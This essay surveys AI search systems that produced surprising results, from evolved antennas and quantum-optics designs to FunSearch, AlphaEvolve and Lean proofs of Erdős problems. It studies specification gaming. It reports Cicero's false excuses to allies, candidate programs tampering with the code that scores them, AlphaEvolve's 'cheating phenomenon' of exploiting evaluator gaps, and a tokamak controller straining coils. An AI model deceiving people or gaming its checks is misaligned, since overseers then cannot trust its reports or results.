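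*Evolving Antennas for Ultra-High Energy Neutrino Detection* (2021) describes designs at an earlier stage. The antennas are for a detector that is designed to pick up radio signals from neutrinos, particles that rarely interact with anything, as they pass through ice. Each candidate consists of two cones, described by six numbers. One program simulates how the antenna responds, and another uses the response to estimate how much ice the detector could monitor. The search evolved 50 antennas over 15 generations, and their scores improved. But an error in the first simulator would carry over into the second, so the highest-scoring design is promising but unconfirmed until someone builds and measures it.

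### A quantum state that seemed impossible

The quantum-optics design in the collection by Dharna and colleagues took longer to reach a laboratory. In 2014 Mario Krenn, a doctoral student in Vienna, was writing a program to design experiments with entangled photons. Photons are entangled when their states are linked so that describing each photon separately cannot capture the link. The number of linked possibilities is the dimension of the entanglement. In Krenn's example, two photons that are either both red or both green have two-dimensional entanglement, and a third shared colour would make it three-dimensional. His experiments mostly used orbital angular momentum instead, which describes how a light wave twists and can take any whole-number value.

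*Automated Search for new Quantum Experiments* (Krenn, Malik and colleagues, 2015) describes a program called Melvin. It placed ordinary laboratory components, such as mirrors, beam splitters and holograms, at random in six possible light paths, which allowed about 10¹⁵ arrangements. For each arrangement it tried, Melvin calculated the resulting quantum state with symbolic algebra and checked whether the state met the researchers' criteria. One photon served as a trigger, and the other three had to be entangled with one another as strongly as possible.

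Melvin could also save a successful arrangement and reuse it as a single component. In a separate task, it searched for arrangements that move light through a repeating cycle of states. It found a three-step cycle in about 90 minutes on average when it could reuse solutions, but found none in 250 hours when it could not.

In the entanglement task, Melvin ran for about 150 hours on a notebook computer and found 51 experiments. Its results included a state with ten dimensions, although Krenn had assumed that nine was the limit. He had given it two crystals, each of which could turn laser light into a pair of photons with three-dimensional entanglement. Three possibilities for each pair make nine combinations.

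The 2015 paper lists a ten-dimensional state as (10,6,5). The numbers mean that one photon is entangled with the other two in ten dimensions, another in six and the last in five. A smaller example, (4,2,2), is

½(|0,0,0⟩ + |1,0,1⟩ + |2,1,0⟩ + |3,1,1⟩).

Each term gives the values of the three photons. The first photon has four possible values and the others have two each, so the entanglement is asymmetric. Such asymmetry requires more than two photons and more than two dimensions.

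Dharna and colleagues explain the tenth dimension by the photons' origin. Krenn had expected each crystal to produce one pair of photons. In the arrangement Melvin found, either the first crystal or the second produced all the photons, and it was impossible to tell from the outcome which one had. Quantum mechanics then combines the two possibilities in a single state, so the photons' origin becomes another property that can be entangled, one that Krenn's limit of nine had not included.

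The 2015 paper gives a more technical account that is hard to reconcile with this one. In its ten-dimensional design, a hologram shifts the twist of some photons before they mix with photons from the other crystal. The design also leaves one path unmixed, and Krenn and colleagues say this excludes events in which a single crystal produced both pairs. Krenn may have been recalling a different arrangement, or the retelling may have merged the discovery with the theory that followed. Either way, the components were ordinary, and the limit of nine was Krenn's assumption, not a rule in the program.

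The result exceeded a supposed limit, so it could easily have been a bug. Krenn discussed it with his supervisor, Anton Zeilinger, for several days before realizing that the program had rediscovered a technique he had not known about, from a 1991 experiment by Zou, Wang and Leonard Mandel. The symbolic calculations probably helped, since people could read the intermediate steps.

Krenn, Hochrainer and colleagues (2016), in *Entanglement by Path Identity*, describe the 1991 experiment. Two crystals share a laser, and between them they produce one pair of photons. If the first crystal sends its pair along paths a and b, and the second along c and d, the state is

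(|a⟩|b⟩ + |c⟩|d⟩) / √2.

The experimenters lined up path b with path d, so that a photon there could have come from either crystal. The state became

(|a⟩ + |c⟩)|d⟩ / √2.

One photon is now in path d, and its partner is in a combination of a and c, although nothing has acted on the partner directly. Recognizing this effect partly substituted for a physical test, because it had already been observed in a laboratory, though nobody had used it to create entanglement before. *Quantum Indistinguishability by Path Identity* (2021), a review of the field, calls the idea a "sleeping beauty" in its subtitle.

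Krenn and colleagues then generalized it by hand. In one of their designs, two crystals produce horizontally polarized photon pairs and two others produce vertically polarized pairs. The paths overlap so that four detectors can fire together only if both horizontal crystals produce a pair or both vertical ones do. This creates four-photon entanglement from pairs that were not initially entangled. Krenn says that he and his coauthors did not invent the paper's central idea and only analysed what the computer had shown them.

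### The link to graph theory

Krenn's group also counted the ways to combine several photon sources and got 1, 1, 6 and 6,240 for one, two, three and four sources. They looked up this sequence in an online encyclopedia of integer sequences and found a match in graph theory, the study of points (vertices) joined by lines (edges).

Krenn, Gu and Zeilinger (2017), in *Quantum Experiments and Graphs*, explain the connection. Each photon path is a vertex, and each crystal is an edge that joins the two paths into which it sends a pair. All the detectors fire together only when the crystals that produced pairs cover every path exactly once. Mathematicians call such a set of edges a perfect matching, and each perfect matching adds one term to the quantum state. For example, a design with four paths and six crystals has three perfect matchings, and its state is

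(|0,0,0,0⟩ + |1,1,1,1⟩ + |2,2,2,2⟩) / √3.

All four photons have the same value, which may be 0, 1 or 2. Physicists call this a GHZ state, after Greenberger, Horne and Zeilinger.

The graphs soon exposed a mistake. In 2016 the group had claimed that adding crystals would produce GHZ states with more photons in more dimensions. But with six paths and three layers of three crystals, one crystal from each layer can combine to make a fourth perfect matching. The state then has an unwanted extra term, |1,2,1,2,0,0⟩. Krenn and colleagues proved that the basic method cannot avoid this when a three-dimensional state has more than four photons:

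1. Two perfect matchings with no edge in common form closed loops. If there are several loops, someone could take one matching's edges in one loop and the other's in the rest, which would make an extra matching. A GHZ state therefore needs a single loop through every vertex.
2. Each edge of a third matching divides this loop in two. If there is an even number of vertices on each side, the new edge and some edges of the loop make an extra matching.
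3. If the numbers are always odd, two of the new edges start at neighbouring vertices and cross. Those two and some edges of the loop make an extra matching.
4. With four vertices, the two crossing edges are the whole of the third matching, so nothing extra appears.

The people who studied Melvin's output, not Melvin itself, made this mistake by generalizing too far. A proof revealed the error before anyone had to build the six-photon device. Mathematicians are still studying such graphs, for instance in *Connectivity Bounds for GHZ Graphs* (2026).

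### What the laboratories measured

Kysela, Erhard and colleagues (2019) tested the principle with real light in *Experimental High-Dimensional Entanglement by Path Identity*. They lined up three crystals so that photon pairs from each left along the same paths. Both photons in a pair had a twist of 0, 2 or −2, depending on the crystal. The team then measured fidelity, which is 100 per cent when the state is exactly the intended one. Fidelity averaged 87.5 per cent for three different three-dimensional states and 89.8 per cent for two-dimensional states, so adding a crystal reduced it only slightly.

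The design on paper put the element that adds twist in the path of the new photons. That element works properly only if both photons pass through its centre, but in practice they spread out by about a degree, so Kysela and colleagues put it in the laser beam in front of the crystal instead.

Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *On-chip quantum interference between the origins of a multi-photon state*, tested an effect that the graphs had suggested. Four photon sources on a silicon chip could produce a group of four photons in two ways, each using a different pair of sources. When the researchers changed the phase of the light, the two ways alternately reinforced and cancelled each other. If they cancelled perfectly, the four detectors would never all fire at once, even though every source kept producing photon pairs.

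The researchers measured visibility, which is the difference between the highest and lowest counts divided by their sum. The best result was 78.3 per cent, against an estimated maximum of 84 per cent for their equipment. Counts of photon pairs stayed nearly flat, except for a small fluctuation in one combination of detectors. This ruled out the obvious alternative explanation, that the sources were simply getting brighter and dimmer.

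Qian, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Multiphoton non-local quantum interference controlled by an undetected photon*, observed the same effect using crystals and mirrors on a table, with a visibility of about 75 per cent. Changing the phase of one photon changes how often the other three arrive together, even if nobody detects the first. The researchers call the effect non-local because the phase control and some of the detectors could in principle be too far apart for any signal to pass between them in time. But their apparatus was about a metre across, and they left testing the effect at such distances for later.

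Together these experiments are good evidence for the principle, but they do not test the ten-dimensional design itself. The 2015 paper presents that design as a calculation, although Krenn and colleagues said at the time that they were building several of the 51 experiments. Researchers worked out the four-photon effect themselves, using graphs. The search contributed one strange arrangement, which was valuable largely because Krenn spent days trying to understand it.

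### The reactor that worked too well

The fusion controller would rank with the ST5 antenna if a physical trial were the only criterion. It ran a real tokamak, a ring-shaped reactor that holds hot plasma in place with magnetic fields, at the Swiss Plasma Center in Lausanne. Researchers had trained a neural network to set the reactor's magnetic coils, rewarding it for controlling the plasma. The centre's physicists had spent years refining conventional controllers and doubted that a network could match them. The first successful network kept the plasma stable for two seconds. Dharna and colleagues quote a 2023 interview in which Martin Riedmiller, a lead researcher on the project, recalls the physicists being in awe because they had thought it was impossible.

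But the controller had relied on the auxiliary coils, and the physicists asked the team not to use them that way again because of the mechanical strain. The trial did not penalize that strain, and a two-second run would not necessarily reveal damage that builds up over many runs. Riedmiller does not mention any actual damage, and the physicists objected because of what they already knew about their machine. A design can therefore work in reality and still be unacceptable because it violates a constraint nobody stated.

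The antenna team had an easier task, because space missions already write down limits on weight, size and signal for outside contractors to meet, and the search could presumably use much the same list. But nobody had needed to write down that the coils were unsuitable, because no engineer building a controller by hand would have used them. Dharna and colleagues argue that many of the worst safety failures may come from assumptions like this, which experts find too obvious to mention.

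Still, both teams ran into a constraint they had not written down, and both handled it by removing options. Linden and colleagues learned from building their first antennas that branches were hard to make, so they removed branches from the search. The fusion team removed the auxiliary coils from the controller's options. Neither team simply added a penalty to the score, which a search might have accepted in return for better performance elsewhere. However, a ban also excludes harmless uses, which might include a brief, gentle pulse from the auxiliary coils.

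The antenna team could discover their constraint by trial and error, since a badly made antenna wasted only some wire and a few days' work. The fusion team depended on physicists who understood the strain and spoke up. Without them, the team might have learned of the problem only when a longer trial broke the reactor.

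## Surprising results in games and mathematics with exact checks

The fusion team needed physicists to point out the strain because nobody had written down everything the reactor could not stand. A game of Go comes with such a list. The rules say which moves are legal and who has won, and the players have agreed to be judged by nothing else. Many mathematical problems are similar, since a definition settles whether an object is a solution. When people can state a property exactly and check for it reliably, the case for accepting a surprising result is short:

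1. People want any object that has the property.
2. The evaluator accepts an object only if it has the property.
3. So people want every object the evaluator accepts, however odd it looks and however the search found it.

In the made-up example of 10 discoveries and 100 exploits, a check that rejected every exploit would leave only the discoveries, even if there were a million exploits. But the property it checks for may not be quite what people want, or the check may accept objects that lack it.

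### Moves that experts had dismissed

AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, in the second game of their 2016 match. Its move 37 was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally next to an opponent's stone. Dharna and colleagues quote an interview in which David Silver, who was in Seoul with the AlphaGo team, explains that players learn to make this move on the third or fourth line from the edge of the board. AlphaGo made it on the fifth, and some players thought the operator had misplaced the stone. Staff in DeepMind's London office spent the next hour or two trying to work out the purpose of the move.

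The rules of Go determine only who wins the whole game, so the win does not prove that Move 37 was good, since a strong player can win despite a mistake. AlphaGo's training is better evidence for the move, because the program had improved by playing against itself and building on whatever won, which tends to weed out losing habits. A program penalized for moves that people rarely play might never have tried this one. People have also tested such ideas since. Silver says a later version, AlphaGo Zero, rediscovered the standard corner sequences that humans had refined over many centuries, then replaced some of them with its own. Top players now study and use these new sequences. Marc Lanctot, who worked on AlphaGo, cites a 2023 study which found that human play had improved as a result.

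Poker has equally exact rules but a much noisier score, because a bad player can win a hand by luck. In 2017 a program called Libratus beat top professionals at two-player no-limit Texas Hold'em. Noam Brown, who led the project, says that a person facing a pot of 100 dollars might bet between 25 and 100, or 150 if feeling adventurous. Libratus sometimes bet around 10,000. A professional holding the second-best possible hand could spend five minutes wondering whether the program had the best one or was bluffing. The professionals lost even though the team gave them a record every evening of all the cards Libratus had held that day.

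Experts had ignored such overbets because they associated them with weak players, who often bet everything for no good reason. An evaluator that compared Libratus with good human play would have marked its overbets as errors. Measured by money won, they were sound, provided the program mixed strong hands and bluffs in the right proportions. Brown says that the professionals left the match intending to overbet more, and that the tactic has since become much more common in high-stakes games.

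People do not always adopt a winning strategy that a program finds. Diplodocus, a program from Meta, plays a version of the board game Diplomacy in which players cannot talk. As Germany, usually a land power, it built mostly fleets and left its border with France weak. This worked very well because most French players did not see a fleet as a threat. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player, copied some of the program's ideas but not that opening. He suspects it would improve his average result, but he hates the thought of throwing away a game he might otherwise do well in. The program had maximized its average score, an exact measure that did not account for Zijlstra's wish to avoid disasters.

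Cicero, Meta's program for playing the full game of Diplomacy, including conversation, had a rule that its messages must match its plans. When it planned a move an ally would dislike, it often went silent. Sometimes it later apologized for not having seen the ally's message in time. The rule didn't prevent these excuses because it covered only what Cicero intended to do. Diplomacy players expect to be misled, so nobody was wronged, but most people would object if a program that handled their correspondence did the same.

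### What a cap set is

Mathematical results can be checked in ways that involve no luck. The best-known example from language-model-driven search is the work on cap sets in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, by Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues.

Each point is a list of n digits, each 0, 1 or 2. Adding points means adding the digits in each position and keeping only the remainder after dividing by 3. A cap set is a collection of points in which no three different points add up to all zeros. Three digits add up to zero in this way only if they are all the same or all different. Three different points that add up to all zeros lie on a line, which may wrap around from one side of the grid to the other.

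With two digits there are nine points, in a three-by-three grid. The points (0,0), (0,1) and (0,2) lie on a line, and so do (0,1), (1,2) and (2,0), which form a diagonal that wraps around. Any two points determine the third on their line, so every pair in a cap set rules out one other point. A cap set can be built by hand:

1. Take (0,0) and (0,1). Together they rule out (0,2).
2. Add (1,0). With (0,0) it rules out (2,0), and with (0,1) it rules out (2,2).
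3. Add (1,1). With (0,0) it rules out (2,2) again, with (0,1) it rules out (2,1), and with (1,0) it rules out (1,2).

The set now has four points, and adding any of the other five would put three in a line. No cap set here can be larger. If one had five points, no row could contain three of them, so the rows would contain two, two and one. Three other lines pass through the point that is alone in its row, and together they contain the remaining four points. At least one of these lines must therefore contain two of the four as well as the lone point, which makes three in a line.

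In two dimensions the order of choosing doesn't matter, because three points rule out at most three of the other six, so a fourth can always be added. In higher dimensions a poor early choice can block many good later ones. Mathematicians know the size of the largest possible set only up to six dimensions, where it is 112. In eight dimensions there are 6,561 points and, by the team's estimate, around 3¹⁶⁰⁰ possibilities to search.

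### How FunSearch found a larger one

FunSearch, which Google DeepMind (2023) announced that December, does not search for cap sets directly. It searches for a short program, the priority function, which gives every point a number. The loop works as follows:

1. A language model receives two earlier priority functions, with the better one second, and writes a new one.
2. A fixed program calculates the priority of every point and sorts the points from highest to lowest.
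3. The fixed program goes down the list and adds each point, unless it would complete a line with two points already in the set.
4. Another function checks the finished set. If the set is a cap set, its size becomes the score, and otherwise the new priority function gets no score.
5. The system stores functions that pass, and favours the high-scoring and shorter ones when it picks the next pair.

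The system keeps several separate populations of functions and periodically replaces the worst half of them with copies from the best, so that one early success does not dominate the whole search. The search started with a priority function that assigned zero to every point and then drew about a million samples from the language model.

The language model's priority function controlled only the order in which the fixed program tried the points, so a poor function could produce a small cap set but not an invalid one. In eight dimensions, the search found a cap set of 512 points, while the largest previously known had 496. Anyone with the list can confirm the result in seconds with a simple program that computes the third point on the line through each of the 130,816 pairs and checks that it is not in the set. Running this test separately is important because candidate programs sometimes interfere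 with the code that scores them.

The winning function looks strange. It counts zeros, raises or lowers the priority according to where they fall, and multiplies by 1.5 or 0.5 when certain digits near the start match their counterparts near the end. The researchers could accept the result without deciding whether these rules made sense, but they did read the code, and the matching digits gave them a clue to the structure of the set. They used it to write the set out by hand as four groups of 128 points. One group contains half of the 256 points that have no zeros, chosen by how many of three pairs of digits match.

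### The symmetry in the code

Mathematicians also want to know how fast cap sets can grow as the number of dimensions increases. If c_n is the size of the largest cap set in n dimensions, the capacity is

C = sup c_n^(1/n),

where "sup" means the smallest number that none of the values exceeds. Every cap set gives a lower bound for C. The four points in the grid give 4^(1/2) = 2, and the 512 points give 512^(1/8), or about 2.181. The best bounds come from admissible sets, which are recipes for combining small cap sets into very large ones. Each vector in an admissible set has n digits, of which exactly w are not zero, and no two vectors have their zeros in the same places. For any three of the vectors, there must also be a position where their digits are 0, 1 and 2 in some order, or where two are 0 and the third is not.

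FunSearch first found a full admissible set with n = 12 and w = 7, which has 792 vectors. This raised the lower bound from 2.2180 to 2.2184. The researchers then noticed that the priority function treated the 12 positions as four groups of three. They checked the set and found a symmetry nobody had asked for, in which rotating the digits within any one group leaves the whole set unchanged.

So they restricted the program to sets with this kind of symmetry. That excluded most possible answers but made the search small enough to attempt with many more digits. With 15 digits, the bound rose to 2.2194. With 24 digits, a partial set of 237,984 vectors raised it to 2.2202.

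Romera-Paredes and colleagues call this the largest improvement to the lower bound in 20 years, though it is still small compared with the remaining gap to the best upper bound, 2.756. The exact check confirmed the first set but could not have shown the symmetry. People found that because the search had produced readable code instead of a bare list of vectors.

FunSearch also produced rules for packing items into as few bins as possible when the items arrive one at a time. In a test with 100,000 simulated items, its rule used 0.03 per cent more bins than a theoretical minimum. The usual rule, which puts each item in the fullest bin with room for it, used 3.79 per cent more. The evaluator could check exactly that each packing was valid and count the bins, but only for the items tested. Unlike the cap set, which is valid everywhere, the rule might perform differently in a warehouse with a different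 mix of sizes.

### AlphaEvolve and the step from examples to proofs

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, extends the method to whole files of code. FunSearch evolved functions of 10 to 20 lines and needed millions of samples, while AlphaEvolve can evolve hundreds of lines and often needs only thousands of samples. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve's early results included better algorithms for multiplying matrices and a better lower bound for a kissing number, which is the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central one without overlapping. In two dimensions the kissing number is six, because at most six identical coins fit around a seventh.

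Later that year, the mathematician Terence Tao and three co-authors tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) reports that it matched the best known answer in most cases, improved on it in several and fell short in others. The researchers set out to share every problem they tried, including those they attempted only briefly, so the study is more informative about success rates than a collection of the best results would be. They conclude that AlphaEvolve is good at finding things that were within reach but nobody had spent the time to find, and that it is probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new idea.

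One of the 67 problems concerns Kakeya sets. Take a grid with p points along each side, where p is a prime number and lines wrap around at the edges. A Kakeya set contains a complete line in every direction, and mathematicians want to know how small such a set can be. In three dimensions, for primes that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, AlphaEvolve found sets of at most

p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8

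points. For p = 5 the formula gives 53 of the grid's 125 points. The best earlier result had the same first two terms but was less precise about the rest.

AlphaEvolve had been scored on the sets it built for many different primes. A program can build such sets exactly, but only for the primes somebody tries, and a construction that works for those could still fail for another. The team therefore needed a proof, so they gave the construction to Deep Think, another Google system, which produced a formula for the size of the sets and an argument for it. The team compared the formula with the actual sizes for several primes. A third system, AlphaProof, then translated the argument into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.

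These checks did not work in four dimensions. Deep Think's argument used elliptic curves, which were too difficult for AlphaProof, and it gave only an approximate size, which the team could not compare with their counts. The mathematicians checked the proofs for four and five dimensions by hand, so the study's results on this one problem rest on different kinds of checking.

Expert advice also affected what AlphaEvolve found. For a related object called a Nikodym set, it at first produced rather poor two-dimensional constructions. When the researchers told it only that a certain better size was possible, its constructions improved at once, and it eventually found several of that size. In three dimensions its answer was too complicated to analyse, so the researchers simplified the idea by hand and obtained a better bound than either AlphaEvolve or earlier mathematicians had.

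### Checks that are only nearly exact

Georgiev and colleagues also report a "cheating phenomenon", in which the system exploited flaws in the set-up instead of solving the problem. One cause was that a computer cannot always test the condition a mathematician has in mind. Suppose a function must never be negative anywhere between 0 and 0.3. A program cannot try infinitely many points, so it might test 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. Consider

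f(x) = (x − 0.1)(x − 0.2).

The function's values at the four test points are 0.02, 0, 0 and 0.02, so it passes, but at 0.15 it equals −0.0025. If functions like this also earn higher scores, a search will drift towards them even without any general tendency to cheat, because the evaluator misses failures between the test points.

A finer grid makes the check more reliable but still cannot guarantee that the function stays positive between test points. A better test uses a limit on the function's slope. If the slope is never steeper than M and the test points are a distance h apart, the function cannot fall more than Mh/2 below its value at the nearest test point. The slope of f is at most 0.3 in this range, so every tested value would have to be at least 0.015 to guarantee that the function stays positive. Two of the tested values are zero, so f fails. This stricter test will also reject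 some valid functions, which is usually acceptable when a record has to be true.

Rounding causes a similar problem. Computers store most numbers only approximately, so a program that packs discs of radius 1 might accept centres 1.999999 apart when they should be at least 2 apart. A search that rewards tighter packings will tend to use all of that allowance, and many new records beat the old ones only in a late decimal place. Researchers can easily fix this by enlarging the whole arrangement until the discs no longer overlap, then measuring it again. For other problems, they can replace the decimals with whole numbers or fractions, which a computer can handle exactly.

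The score that guides the search does not have to be exact. In a problem about cylinders that all touch one another, a score based on the distances between cylinders gave better results than the obvious score, the number of touching pairs, because it rewarded near misses and so gave the search a direction to improve in. But a near miss does not solve the problem, so the distance score is a proxy, and somebody still has to check the final arrangement against the strict definition.

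### A correct proof of an easier problem

Proof-checking in Lean avoids rounding errors and untested points. But it establishes only that the proof supports the statement as typed, which can differ from the intended problem, sometimes because of a small convention. In Lean, for instance, 2 − 3 equals 0 if both are natural numbers, so a formula copied from a textbook may not mean what it did on paper.

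The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of open problems. In late November 2025, news spread that Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, had proved problem 124 in Lean on its own. In Anh Nguyễn's forum discussion *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (2025), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard immediately asked whether the formal statement matched what Erdős meant and whether somebody had already solved the problem, neither of which Lean can answer.

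The problem begins with a few whole numbers, each at least 3, for which the fractions 1/(d − 1) add up to at least 1. The numbers 3, 4 and 7 will do, since 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. List the powers of each: 1, 3, 9 and so on, then 1, 4, 16 and so on, then 1, 7, 49 and so on. The question is whether every large enough whole number is a sum of entries from these lists, using each entry at most once. It has a short answer:

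1. Merge the lists in increasing order. A known result, Brown's criterion, covers any such list that starts with 1. If each entry is at most one more than the sum of all earlier entries, every positive whole number is a sum of distinct entries.
2. Take any entry x greater than 1. For each starting number d, the powers of d below x add up to at least (x − 1)/(d − 1).
3. The fractions 1/(d − 1) add up to at least 1, so all the entries below x add up to at least x − 1. The condition in the first step therefore holds, and the answer is yes.

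Erdős and three colleagues posed a harder version of the problem in their original 1996 paper. In that version, the lists may not use 1, or any chosen number of the smallest powers, and the starting numbers must have no common factor. Brown's criterion no longer applies because the merged list does not start with 1. Erdős left out the restriction on small powers when he repeated the problem in two collections in 1997, and the formal statement followed this easier version. Mindplex's *Harmonic's AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes Tao's explanation that the omission made the problem a consequence of Brown's criterion, which nobody had noticed until Aristotle solved the problem within hours.

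Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that collects Erdős's problems, wrote in the discussion Nguyễn opened that the proof was correct and that Erdős had asked the question in at least one place. But he considered it about as hard as a competition problem, thought the proof appeared to have no bearing on the harder version, and doubted that anyone had seriously tried to solve the problem in 30 years. He speculated that Erdős might have miswritten it.

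It seems unfair to call Aristotle's proof an exploit in the full sense, since people gave the program the easier reading and it proved exactly that statement. If there was an exploit, it was the claim that a 30-year-old problem had been solved. The proof was also useful because it showed that the published wording was too weak to express the interesting question. Quanta Magazine (2026) notes that Erdős sometimes stated problems ambiguously and that Bloom had to decide on the most sensible version of each. That decision is part of the specification, and a proof checker cannot make it.

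Mathematicians have learned to guard this step. For another of the problems, number 367, Gemini Deep Think found a proof in about ten minutes, and a mathematician rewrote it in simpler terms. According to an account quoted in Feedbagel's *AI-Assisted Mathematical Problem Solving*, Boris Alexeev then used Aristotle to put the proof into Lean, but wrote the final statement by hand "to guard against AI exploits". This is a good use of a person's time because a short statement is far easier to read carefully than a long proof.

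### The results of 2026

In early 2026, Aristotle and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro together produced a Lean proof for Erdős problem 728. Sothanaphan's *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* translates the proof into ordinary mathematics and describes the problem as the first Erdős problem that people regard as fully resolved by an AI system working autonomously.

Not every result had a formal proof. In February, OpenAI tried an internal model on ten research problems from the First Proof challenge. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that the answers are hard to verify without experts because each is a long argument in a specialized field.

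In May OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved a conjecture about unit distances that Erdős made in 1946. He conjectured that, for some constant C, any n points in a plane have at most n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs exactly one unit apart. The term C/log log n shrinks towards zero as n increases, so this bound grows only slightly faster than n.

Formal versions of the disproof differ in strength. An entry in Reservoir, the package registry for Lean, contains a proof that for every C, some arbitrarily large sets of points break the limit, which is the negation of Erdős's conjecture. The entry notes that it does not prove the stronger claim that the exponent can stay above 1 by a fixed amount. It also lists the three standard axioms on which the proof depends and confirms that the file contains no "sorry", which Lean users write in place of a missing step. Such a list shows readers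 what the computer has checked, and one would have prevented some confusion over problem 124.

At the start of August, OpenAI published a further set of results in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. They came from an internal version of Astra, the model it released in September. Willison (2026) points out that OpenAI supplied Lean files but did not disclose how many other problems it had tried without success. Scientific American reports that experts who read the paper said two of the most exciting results drew on recent work by others without properly citing it. OpenAI's press release had said that the problems had seen no progress for at least a decade. A valid proof can still be less of a discovery than it seemed, because Lean checks the proof's logic but not the origin of its ideas.

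A fixed list of problems gives a better idea of how often a system succeeds. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom chose 68 of the 652 problems still open on Bloom's website, for their interest and difficulty, and stated each in Lean. They gave five AI systems a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra scored 3 per cent, or about two problems. Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, cites Bloom's estimate that AI had previously solved only three to five Erdős problems of this standard, so the many announcements about Erdős problems mostly concerned easier ones.

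The largest release came on 6 October, when OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the model attempted roughly 4,000 problems and that the company published the results it judged significant enough. The claims include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about which problems computers can solve even approximately. Mathematicians have not confirmed the proof, and the independent panel that OpenAI consulted has not endorsed the findings. OpenAI says that some results have been checked more thoroughly than others, and that proofs without a formal version may contain errors.

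OpenAI withdrew three papers within 24 hours of releasing 722 manuscripts (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems*, a wrong sign had invalidated an argument in one paper, and two others were affected. OpenAI also revised 14 more manuscripts to correct proofs, statements, assumptions and citations. Mint also reports that OpenAI claimed in September to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI says that its model spent 88 hours on the solution and that formalizing and verifying it took another 17, but Mint still calls it a proposed solution.

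By early October 2026, the results stood as follows:

| Result | Who or what has checked it | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Cap set of 512 points | A short program that anyone can run | Certain |
| Kakeya sets in three dimensions | Lean | Machine-checked for every prime of the stated kind |
| Kakeya sets in four and five dimensions | Georgiev and colleagues, by hand | Expert-checked |
| Erdős problem 124 | Lean, then mathematicians who compared the versions | Easier version proved, harder one untouched |
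| Erdős problem 728 | Lean | Machine-checked, and widely regarded as resolved |
| Ten results of August 2026 | Lean, with experts reading the paper | Formal proofs public, credit disputed for two |
| October manuscripts with Lean proofs | Lean | Logic checked, but experts still have to assess the statements and their importance |
| October manuscripts without Lean proofs | Few people outside OpenAI so far | Unconfirmed |

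The three withdrawals and 14 revisions make up about 2 per cent of the 722 manuscripts, but hardly anyone had had time to read most of the papers, so this is not an error rate. Some of the corrections also don't count against Lean, because they concerned citations, which it does not check, or statements and assumptions, which a person has to compare with the original problem. A reader who finds a surprising theorem in a manuscript with no formal proof is in much the same position as Krenn with his tenth dimension, and will have to spend some days working out whether to believe it.

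## Experiments with search that has no fixed objective

An exact check can confirm a solution but does little to help a search find one, so researchers usually add a score that rises as candidates get closer to the goal, as with the cylinders that nearly touched. In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) argue that on hard problems this score can prevent a search from succeeding, and that the search may do better if it ignores the goal. Their proposal also bears on specification gaming, because such a search has no objective to game.

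### The case against objectives

The argument concerns stepping stones, which are solutions that score poorly themselves but from which a search can reach much better ones. It runs as follows:

1. A search that selects by closeness to the goal keeps whatever looks closest now.
2. On a hard problem, the steps that lead to a solution often look no closer to it than other candidates do, and some look further away.
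3. The search therefore discards those steps and settles on a candidate that no small change can improve.

An objective with this effect is called deceptive. Lehman and Stanley give the example of a Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that grips a finger at each end. Pulling the fingers apart doesn't free them. They have to be pushed together first, which seems to make things worse. A search that scored each attempt by the distance between the fingers would keep favoring attempts that pull them apart.

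Lehman and Stanley think that deception gets worse as goals become more ambitious. A designer could avoid it by rewarding each stepping stone in turn, as researchers sometimes do with a series of graded tasks, but the designer has to know the stepping stones in advance. Lehman and Stanley later developed this argument in their book *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* (2015). Dharna and colleagues cite the book for the principle that low-scoring states with interesting properties can be essential to later success.

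In a doctoral dissertation that Stanley supervised, Woolley (2012) looked for direct evidence. Visitors to the website Picbreeder had evolved pictures by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked, with no target in mind. Woolley made such pictures the target for the same kind of search. The program had already drawn each picture once, so a failed search could not mean that it was unable to draw it. He concludes that stepping stones often do not resemble the final objective, so a search that aims at the objective may miss a solution that exists.

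In specification gaming, the search finds a high-scoring solution that is worth little. Deception is a different failure, in which the highest-scoring solution may be exactly what people want but the search never reaches it. The same candidate can contribute to both. Karl Sims's falling creatures scored well without walking, and they may also have kept walkers from evolving.

The claim that ambitious objectives are deceptive is partly true by definition. Lehman and Stanley call a problem deceptive if a reasonable evolutionary algorithm will not solve it in a reasonable time, so most hard problems count as deceptive, whatever makes them hard. Their more interesting claim, which they tested, is that a search can solve some of these problems by ignoring the goal.

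### How novelty search works

Their alternative, novelty search, rewards a candidate for behaving differently from earlier ones. The designer chooses a behaviour descriptor, and the program repeats these steps:

1. Run each candidate in the population and record its descriptor.
2. Compare it with the rest of the population and with an archive of earlier candidates, and find the k whose descriptors are nearest.
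3. Score the candidate by its mean distance from those k neighbours.
4. Add it to the archive if the score is above a threshold.
5. Copy and vary the candidates with the highest scores.

If b(x) is the descriptor of candidate x, and μ₁ to μₖ are its nearest neighbours, the score is

ρ(x) = (1/k) × [dist(b(x), b(μ₁)) + … + dist(b(x), b(μₖ))].

Lehman and Stanley set k to 15 in their maze experiments, according to *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017), which reran them. *Novelty Search makes Evolvability Inevitable* (2020) mentions versions of novelty search that add the most novel candidates to the archive and versions that add random ones.

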